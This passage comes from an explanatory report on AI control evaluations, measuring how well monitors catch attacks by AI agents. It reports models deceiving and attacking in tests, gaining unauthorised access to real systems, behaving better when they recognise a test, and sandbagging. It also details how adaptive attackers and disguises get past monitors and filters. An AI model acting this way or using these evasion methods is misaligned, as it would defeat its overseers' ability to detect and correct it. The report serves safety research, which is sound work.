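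Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 clearly did better, but they also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

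Suppose that Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5 only in that it never attacks once it suspects a test. For the attack rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. The 0.3% comes from a single attack in 300 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.8%, but even then Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in about 97% of runs. That is possible, especially if models often recognise tests without mentioning it, as Heidari and colleagues' results suggest. But 97% is a high rate, and it seems more likely that training improved the model somewhat and test awareness explains the rest of the drop.

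The share that would carry over to real use is much harder to estimate. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. Awareness of being tested would have to stop only about five in eight attacks to explain the whole drop. The 30% and the 0.3% don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's simulations and AISI's challenges used different scenarios and counted different actions. But a developer that had seen only one of these results would have a very incomplete idea of how Mythos 5.1 behaves.

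Repeating OpenAI and Apollo's experiment on the newer models would help. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack after researchers had suppressed its thoughts about being tested, the case that better training explains its refusals would be much stronger. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be less informative, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also most obviously call for restraint.

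### Thinking that nothing is real

A model can also think that its environment is simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its ethics. This can make it behave worse in a test than in deployment, because it may carry out an attack that it believes will hurt nobody when it would refuse to attack a real person. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as made up in 89% of the runs in AISI's broader test, which makes its 32% difficult to interpret. The two kinds of suspicion bias the measured rate in opposite directions, so an evaluator who counted them together as "awareness" would not know whether the result was too high or too low.

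Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against disregarding misconduct whenever a model has said that nothing is real, because models also say this when they are wrong. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The evaluators had given those models the false belief, whereas Mythos 5 arrived at it by itself at AISI.

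Models can also mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. At that rate, a company with 20,000 runs a week would see these signs in about 150 of them. An agent that is careless whenever it thinks nothing is real will therefore sometimes be careless with real systems, so bad behaviour in a test is useful evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, because a schemer could pass it too.

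### The danger of over-interpretation

Some researchers think evaluators already read too much into what models do in tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, and enthusiasts concluded that she had invented a compound word. Sceptics replied that she might simply have seen some water and a bird. Herbert Terrace, who had raised hopes with his own chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings and decided that Nim had mostly been copying and responding to his teachers.

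Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions, attribute human traits to models too readily, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence for it. A model that deceives somebody after being prompted to pursue a goal at all costs may only be doing what the prompt seemed to ask. Researchers can't tell whether this is the case without a comparison that changes only the prompt.

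This objection is strong against striking transcripts, including the most quoted ones from the AISI incident, but weaker against the replays, which varied one kind of information over hundreds of runs and compared several models. The replays still support a narrower conclusion than scheming. Mythos 5 used deception, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to finish the task it had been given, and their results can be explained without a secret goal. The term "motivated reasoning" also comes from human psychology, and the researchers can describe the pattern without it, as a tendency to produce bad arguments in one direction.

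The same caution applies to evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves better in tests is not necessarily hiding anything. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded this behaviour was not malicious in Claude Sonnet 4.5, since people also behave better when they think somebody is watching. Vishwarupe and colleagues make no claim about what a model is aware of. If a model's behaviour changes with the setting, for whatever reason, a claim based only on test settings needs to be narrower.

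That reply is sound about how to word claims, but the cause still matters because a developer who wants to predict when the behaviour will change needs to know what triggers it. If the developer replaced exam-style questions with realistic tasks, a model that had only learned to be polite around such questions would probably behave consistently, while a schemer would look for any remaining signs of a test.

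### When the attacker is told to attack

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Evaluation awareness mainly threatens the second kind. The attack runs of a control evaluation don't test whether the stand-in will misbehave, because the evaluator tells it to attack. Recognising the test should therefore not change its behaviour.

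In the terms of Vishwarupe and colleagues, the evaluator is trying to make the test harsher than deployment. If the stand-in attacker does its best on every attempt, and the real agent is no more capable and has no better choice of opportunities, the rate of undetected successful attacks should be no higher in deployment than in the test. This upper limit is a stable claim unless the stand-in holds back, because a model that deliberately fails at attacks makes the monitor look better than it is. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by using a stand-in that has no reason to protect the agent under test, such as a human expert or a model that the developer trusts.

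The instruction to attack gives less protection to the rest of the evaluation. A company sets its alarm threshold from honest runs, in which the agent has not been told to do anything unusual. If the agent works more carefully when it recognises a test, a threshold that flags 5% of its test runs might flag 8% of its real ones. Reviewers would then receive 60% more innocent transcripts than the company planned for, even if the mix of work stayed the same.

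The monitor is usually a model too, and it could recognise a staged attack. It might then flag the attack because the scenario looks artificial, but miss a similar one in ordinary work. Under the broader definition of trust, calling a monitor trusted means claiming that its differential is close to zero for everything that matters to safety. A weak model may be less able to scheme, but Heidari and colleagues found that even models far smaller than the leading ones distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use. Developers should therefore test for the differential in the monitor as well as the agent, for instance by comparing the monitor's scores on staged attacks before and after removing the most obvious signs of staging.

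An instructed attacker also knows that it is attacking, whereas Mythos 5 often reasoned as if it were not attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic thinks its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A red team whose attackers all understand their role may never produce a transcript like that. The company's 95% catch rate would then describe attacks by agents that knew they were doing harm, and could be too high for an agent that had convinced itself it was doing its job.

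## Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The company's red team knew that it was attacking, but suppose it didn't know how the monitor worked and didn't learn from one attempt to the next over its 200 attempts. A 95% catch rate against this team would support a different conclusion than the same rate against an attacker that had studied the monitor first or revised its attacks after each failure.

Evaluators can choose from a range of attack policies, which differ in what the attacker knows about the safeguards and what it can change.

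| Attack policy | What the attacker knows | What it can change | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Nothing about this monitor | Nothing | The monitor catches these attacks and close copies of them |
| Model told to attack | The task and the harmful objective | How it attacks each task | The monitor catches what this model comes up with unpractised |
| Adaptive attacker | How the defence works, or how earlier attempts went | Its whole approach, after any attempt | This much skill, time and access did not find a way through |
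| Assumed best response | Every miss rate the evaluator has measured | Its choice among the options the evaluator has listed | An attacker limited to those options should do no better than the stated rate |

A fixed script takes little effort to run and never changes, so an evaluator can run it after every update to check that the monitor has not got worse. It shows little about how well the monitor catches attacks that are not in the script. In DARPA's 1999 test, even the best detectors missed most new attacks. A model told to attack writes something new for each task, and an adaptive attacker, which can be a model or a person, also learns from the defence. With an assumed best response, the evaluator works out what an attacker who knew the measured miss rates would choose, as with the smuggler who sends everything through the small port, and nobody carries out an attack.

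The same monitor can have very different miss rates under these policies. Suppose that 12 of the red team's 200 attempts used one kind of disguise, and that the monitor missed 8 of those 12 but only 2 of the other 188. The overall miss rate is 5%. An attacker who knew these results would use that disguise every time and get past the monitor about 67% of the time. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 90%, but even 35% is seven times the overall rate. The company could calculate this from the results it already has. An adaptive attacker might do better still by inventing a disguise the red team hadn't thought of.

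### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard practice in cryptography is to design a system on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a good military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. This became Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. The principle doesn't require designers to publish their system.

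A company that followed the principle would show its red team the monitor's instructions, its threshold and its scores on past attacks. If the monitor still caught 95% of attacks, the company would no longer need to argue about what the agent might have read or guessed. If the rate fell sharply, the company would know how much its safety depended on the agent not knowing these details.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a monitor usually has no key. Someone who knows everything about a good cipher except the key would still have to search impossibly long for it, but someone who knows everything about a monitor can work out which attacks it will miss. Random checks are the nearest thing to a key. Suppose reviewers also read a random 5% of the transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag, and always recognise an attack. The agent may know about this policy, but it can't know which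 transcripts they will pick. The disguise that worked 67% of the time would now work about 63% of the time. That is a small improvement for a single attack, but if the monitor missed 20 attacks, the reviewers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

### The record in machine-learning security

Researchers have repeatedly taken defences that did well against standard attacks and tested them with attacks designed specifically for them. The early studies concerned image classifiers and "adversarial examples", which are images with changes that a person hardly notices but that make the classifier give a wrong answer.

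In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting images altered to fool a classifier. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew how it was trained but had no copy of it, and one who knew everything about it. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack for that detector, it succeeded every time with alterations only about 10% larger. Against fully informed attackers, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images.

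The 98.5% accurately measured how the detector did against an attacker who didn't know it was there. The company's 95% could also be accurate but uninformative about an attacker who knew more.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference whose designers had claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access. They defeated six completely and one partly, but could not show that the claims for the other two were too high. One of those two claims was comparatively modest, and it held because the designers had tested their defence with a strong attack. They reported that the classifier got only about 16% of altered images right under that attack.

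By 2020 researchers had largely accepted that they should test defences adaptively, and nearly all new defences came with such a test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and found that every one protected much less than its designers had reported. The designers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

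When the field turned to language models, many researchers went back to fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) studied twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules; in a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones, and the rate for a third defence rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71%.

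One of the twelve defences relied partly on a secret. Adaptive attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, and 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it. These results suggest that secrecy stopped some attacks, but far fewer than the designers would have hoped.

Researchers probably didn't get these results by choosing easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors of this kind. Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that was claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, apart from two with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues had more freedom because they chose defences to cover a variety of ideas, though Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected.

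A better reason for caution is that these attackers had advantages that a scheming agent may lack. They could usually examine the defence or watch its responses, they had plenty of computing power, and a failed attempt had no consequences for them. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how often such an agent would succeed. The record is much better evidence that fixed attacks are a poor test, because defences that gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks scored about as well on fixed ones as a strong defence would have. A good score on fixed attacks therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anybody's opinion of the defence.

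### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers concluded that anyone who proposes a defence must test it against attacks designed for it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it. The order matters when a company improves its monitor. Suppose the developers study the red team's results, train the monitor to recognise the successful disguise, and run the same 200 attempts again. If it now misses 2 of them, the miss rate appears to have fallen from 5% to 1%. But those attempts are now a fixed script for the new monitor, and the developers used them to build it. To find out whether the new monitor is better against an attacker who adapts, the red team has to study it and design new attempts.

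The thirteen defences of 2020 show that trying to follow the rule is not enough, since nearly all of their designers had done so. Nasr and colleagues point out that designers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own defences. But designers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking. A designer whose first few attacks fail can publish a result or release a product, while an outsider who wants to break the defence has no result until an attack succeeds. A company would test its monitor better by giving the details to people who gain from beating the monitor.

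A red team can show that a defence can fail by finding one successful attack, but it can't prove that the defence is secure, however many attacks it tries. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is stronger evidence for the defence when the attackers put in more effort. "The red team found no attack that worked more than 5% of the time" could describe an afternoon's work, or six months' work by specialists who had their own copy of the monitor. Evaluators who run adaptive tests should therefore report how long the attackers spent, how many attempts they made, what access they had and whether they could see the monitor's scores.

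### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose the company is choosing between two monitors, and their makers report undetected success rates of 2.5% and 5%. The lower rate indicates a better monitor only if both makers measured the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that a given kind of attacker achieves a given kind of goal under given conditions. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Similarly, comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate wouldn't show which treatment is better, however many patients the trials had.

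Mistakes of this sort are easy to make with success rates because evaluators combine repeated attempts in different ways. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method's inventors had generated 392 replies to each request and counted only the most promising one, while the second method got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the comparison could not show which method was better. In an experiment on Llama 2, an older model, Chouldechova and colleagues made 160 requests 50 times each without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.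 Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different judge.

Counting only the best of several attempts can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose, for simplicity, that every missed attack succeeds. Monitor A misses 10% of attacks on every task, while monitor B misses every attack on a fifth of the tasks and catches every attack on the rest.

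| What the evaluator counts | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on each task | 10% | 20% |
| Best of two attempts on each task | 19% | 20% |
| Best of five | 41% | 20% |
| Best of ten | 65% | 20% |
| One attempt, only on the tasks where the monitor is weakest | 10% | 100% |

Monitor A looks twice as good as monitor B when the attacker gets one attempt, but three times as bad when it gets ten. B's failure rate stays at 20% because extra attempts don't help the attacker on tasks where B catches every attack. If the attacker knows which tasks B can't handle, A is ten times better than B.

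Which row to use depends on the attacker the company is worried about. The best of ten is a sensible measure if the attacker can practise on a copy of the monitor and use only the attack that worked, but it makes little sense for an agent that has to make all its attempts on the real system. Monitor A would flag that agent's first attempt 90% of the time, and if the company then shut the agent down, the other nine attempts would never happen. An evaluator who borrows a measure from research on jailbreaks, where failed attempts usually have no consequences, could greatly overstate the risk from an agent that a single flag would stop.

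The number of attempts also complicates two of Nasr and colleagues' results. Their adaptive attackers had many more attempts than the fixed attacks did, so the rise from 1% to more than 95% combines the effects of adapting and trying again. That doesn't matter for judging whether the defence is safe, because a real attacker could do both. To measure the value of adapting alone, an evaluator would have to give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues also report that on a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%. The 100% is the collective result of more than 500 participants in a competition, so it shows that people found weaknesses the search missed, but not that a typical person would beat the search.

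Two evaluators who count attempts in the same way can still disagree about what a success is. A judge, often another AI model, usually decides whether an attack on a language model has worked, and judges make mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share t of real successes and it wrongly counts a share f of failures, the measured rate will average

(t × α) + (f × (1 − α))

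Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers truly beat half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outcomes for each. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system appears safer only because the judge errs differently. They also cite a real case in which a judge that followed simple rules scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge model scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, reversing which model appeared safer.

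Control evaluators have an advantage here because a program can often check whether a side task succeeded. They still have to make sure that the side tasks represent real harm, and that both monitors have the same false-alarm rate and face the same tasks and equally capable attackers.

A comparison of two monitors is fairer if the red team has the same time, access and number of attempts against each and can design different attacks for each. If it adapts its attacks to monitor A and then reuses them on monitor B, B will probably look better than it is.

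### The cost of assuming the worst

An evaluator who can't run a convincing adaptive attack can assume one instead. In *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues for assuming that the agent is a highly capable strategist and knows the safeguards. He reasons that such an agent is plausible, that safeguards that hold against it should also hold against weaker ones, and that an agent's real skill at strategy would be hard to measure. He also thinks these assumptions would make it easier to produce a clear safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. But he has become less enthusiastic about the assumptions, mostly because he doubts that AI companies will produce such safety cases.

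Critics object that worst-case assumptions make useful safeguards look worthless. Korbak, in *AI Control Safety Cases*, calls it "overly conservative" to guard against the best attacks known to humans when dealing with early models, and would instead limit the red team to what the agent is able to do.

The objection has force, as a simple example shows. Suppose a cheap filter catches 95% of attacks by an agent that acts on its first idea, but only 5% of attacks by one that has adapted to the filter. The alternative is for reviewers to read a random 60% of all transcripts, which catches 60% of attacks by either kind of agent. An evaluator who considers only the worst case will choose the reviewers, by 60% to 5%. But if only a fifth of attacks come from agents that adapt, the filter catches

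(0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 77%

and costs far less. The filter catches more attacks than the reviewers as long as adaptive agents make fewer than about 39% of them. The inconsistency of current models is some reason to think the share is still low, but nobody has measured it, and it will probably rise as models become more capable.

So a company has good reason to install the filter even though it fails the worst-case test. Nasr and colleagues similarly call the filters they defeated "useful—but limited", noting that they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy. The company would be mistaken only if it treated the 95% as a limit on what a capable agent could get away with. It should also report the 5% and say which kind of attacker each figure applies to.

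It could also use both safeguards. The reviewers pick transcripts at random, so an agent can't design an attack to avoid them. Together, the safeguards would catch 98% of attacks by agents that act on their first idea and 62% of attacks by agents that adapt. A second filter would be a less reliable addition. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both, but an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that both miss. In experiments on image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences in them. Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past several filters at once. An evaluator therefore can't multiply the filters' miss rates to get an upper limit on the pair's miss rate, and has to let the red team attack them together.

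## When the red team is weaker than the agent

Even a red team that adapts its attacks is limited by its skills, time and tools. If the company's agent has more of any of these, the elicitation gap may let it succeed where the red team failed.

Failed attacks don't prove that a defence is secure, and for the same reason tests of ability give only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says this is well known and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who wrote that evaluations face "an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities".

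The same goes for the company's 5 undetected successes in 200 attempts (2.5%). An agent that could do everything the red team did could match that rate on the same tasks, give or take sampling error, and might be able to do much better. If the red team included specialists who know tricks the agent doesn't, the 2.5% could also be too high.

### Why red teams fall short

Many evaluations stop models too early. On hard tasks, models try something, check it and try again, so their scores depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the evaluator allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the usual token limits for six leading models and averaged the gains.

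| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
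| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. A set of 71 hacking challenges is closer to a red team's work, and all ten models examined on it were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also reached higher scores at large limits, so a limit that was high for last year's model may hide more of this year's model's ability.

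A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the result depended on who built the scaffold. In the setting with the largest difference, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when a model built its own scaffold and by 31 when stronger models built it. A red team that writes its tools in a hurry, or with help from an older model, could easily miss attacks that a deployed agent would manage.

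Other attempts fail because the stand-in attacker refuses. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and a stand-in may do so even when the harm is simulated. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions refusals alongside CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures, none of which reflect the ability under test. It suggests having people clear such obstacles, which is practical only in small samples.

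Refusals can even make the monitor look better. If the stand-in writes that it will not send the $5,000, the monitor may still flag the transcript for mentioning the payment. If 50 of the 190 flagged attempts were refusals like this, the red team would have made only 150 real attacks, and its undetected success rate would be 3.3% instead of 2.5%.

Two hundred attempts may also test very few ideas. A red team that wrote ten plans and tried each 20 times would learn how well those ten work, but more repeats wouldn't show how well an eleventh would work. The evaluator can check for this by counting distinct plans and seeing whether the last few still succeeded in new ways. Outsiders often have different ideas, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) gives this as one reason they can exceed the results of a developer's own tests.

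Finally, the stand-in may be less capable than the agent. Sometimes the company chooses a weak model deliberately, because it is easier to trust not to hold back. This reduces the part of the elicitation gap caused by holding back but increases the part caused by lack of ability. A company could instead instruct both a trusted stand-in and the agent itself to attack, and use the higher of the two success rates. That rate would still be too low if the trusted model couldn't attack well and the agent chose not to.

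### Sandbagging

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts sandbagging with the usual worry about scheming, that a misaligned model will escape notice by performing as well as an aligned one.

If a stand-in attacker could succeed undetected in 10% of attacks but deliberately gave itself away in three out of four of those, the red team would measure an undetected success rate of 2.5%. The lower rate would be attributed to the monitor, even though the stand-in caused it by exposing its own attacks.

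*Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below the model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know. Researchers avoid this problem by building models with a hidden ability that they can verify, then testing whether anyone can recover it.

### Recovering a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers used the password to measure the true score, then tried to reach that score without the password.

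The most successful method was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

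Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed well short of its own full ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones, worked if the locked model already produced some decent answers. It did little if the model started very badly, as it did in mathematics.

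A control evaluator is likely to lack good attack demonstrations to show the agent. These have to come from the red team, and if the agent is better at attacking than anyone on the team, nobody can show it an attack as good as its own best.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods and built models designed to resist elicitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter's team found prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning did so on programming, and adjusting a model's internal activity failed.

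In newer experiments, Le and colleagues found a way to make internal adjustments work. They record a model's internal activity while it answers a few questions honestly, then set the relevant part of that activity to the same level when the model is holding back. On their own eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

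Their method recovered nothing from a hardened model they built, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. On the original hardened model, their method seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%. An attack takes many coherent steps, so the lower figure is more relevant to a control evaluation. The method also needs a few examples of honest behaviour to copy, and a real sandbagger might not provide any.

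In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several elicitation methods on four of the original models. Their own method trains only the few internal components whose connections change most when a model deliberately underperforms. The table shows each model's accuracy after elicitation.

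| Method | Locked model 1 | Locked model 2 | Hardened model 1 | Hardened model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| The researchers' own method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

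No method did best on all four models. An evaluator who had only fine-tuned the second locked model would have reported an accuracy of 18%, although five examples in the prompt would have produced 51%. Fine-tuning may have worked better in the earlier studies because they used different demonstrations and training settings. Its results can also vary widely between runs. In another of Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, it brought a model to 77% on average over five runs, with a spread of 32 points either way. An evaluator should therefore try several methods, repeat the ones that involve training and keep the highest score they can reproduce.

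In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test at UK AISI. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of three or four auditors had to work out which ones did.

In the first phase the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. One of the honest models was an ordinary small model that the builders had padded to look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its mistakes suspicious.

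In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task raised its score above what it achieved with its password. The same training would have exposed Oak, the other sandbagger, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on the hacking tasks where Oak underperformed. Training on other kinds of task recovered hidden performance in Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not in Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered no hidden performance in either.

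Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. That is fairly good news for a control evaluator, who mostly needs the stand-in to attack as well as it can and doesn't have to prove that it was holding back.

Reinforcement learning is less dependable, because a model can learn only from good attempts that it makes. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) tested it on models trained to hold back. On a programming benchmark, one such model passed about 20% of tests when holding back and about 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning left the version most strongly trained to hold back near 20%. Fine-tuning on quality-filtered demonstrations from a smaller model restored its full ability within about 100 training steps.

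The filtering makes this result more encouraging than the earlier one with weak teachers. A control evaluator can likewise collect the successful attacks of several weaker attackers and train a stronger one on them. But if the agent can carry out a kind of attack that none of the weaker attackers ever completes, the evaluator will have no examples of it to train on.

All these models held back because researchers had trained or told them to, which may make their abilities easier to recover. In *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, elicitation worked on models told to sandbag because the extra training made them worse at following their instructions, not because it made them averse to sandbagging. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might not respond the same way. Taylor and colleagues think that real sandbaggers' abilities could be harder to elicit, because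 the models might adapt to the attempt, but that their sandbagging could be easier to spot if they had to reason about their strategy in writing.

### When training teaches the test

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability by adding to it. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating from French. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator can reveal an ability it already has, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies part of the ability. Training on demonstrations may do either, and the score alone doesn't show which.

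In the auditing games, training sometimes raised a model's score by more than the ability it was hiding. Training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, while the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13. Someone who took the whole increase as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability by a factor of nearly three. Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which was partly why the auditors continued to suspect it. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game, because their opponent always responded in the same way and they could succeed by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

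An attacker that trains on the evaluation's own tasks could similarly memorise where one simulated server keeps its passwords. Feedback can cause a milder version of the problem. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct and let them try again if it wasn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token limit added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. A red team gets similar help if it learns after every attempt whether the monitor flagged it. A deployed agent could seldom get this feedback without being caught.

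The evaluator can train the attacker on one set of tasks and test it on another, so that it can't succeed by memory alone. However, training Oak on other tasks did not restore its hidden ability, so this precaution can lead the evaluator to underestimate the attacker's ability, which is the error elicitation was supposed to remove. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to be honest. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill rather than revealed it.

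A company that wants an upper limit on harm can usually accept a figure that is somewhat too high, especially since an agent that works on the same servers for months might learn their layout anyway. But the same figure would be misleading as evidence that a model had been sandbagging.

### A margin for the 5 in 200

For 5 successes in 200 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. It covers only sampling error, the chance variation between one set of 200 attempts and another. With 50 successes in 2,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 1.9% to 3.3%, but the red team would be no more skilled and the elicitation gap would be just as large.

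Suppose the company decided in advance to deploy the agent only if its undetected success rate would be below 10%. The interval's upper end of 5.7% meets this condition. To allow for a stronger attacker, the company could add a safety margin, for instance by assuming that the agent would succeed twice as often as the red team. The upper end would then be about 11.5%, and the company would not deploy the agent. Any multiplier above about 1.7 would lead to the same decision.

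Choosing a margin is hard even when the gap has been measured. The rise from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified can be described as an increase of 29 percentage points, a 1.9-fold increase in the success rate, or a 3.3-fold increase in the odds of success (successes divided by failures). All three describe the same benchmark result, but they give very different results when applied to the monitor.

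| How the company applies the gap | Measured rate | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Multiply the rate by 1.9 | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Multiply the odds by 3.3 | 7.9% | 16.9% |
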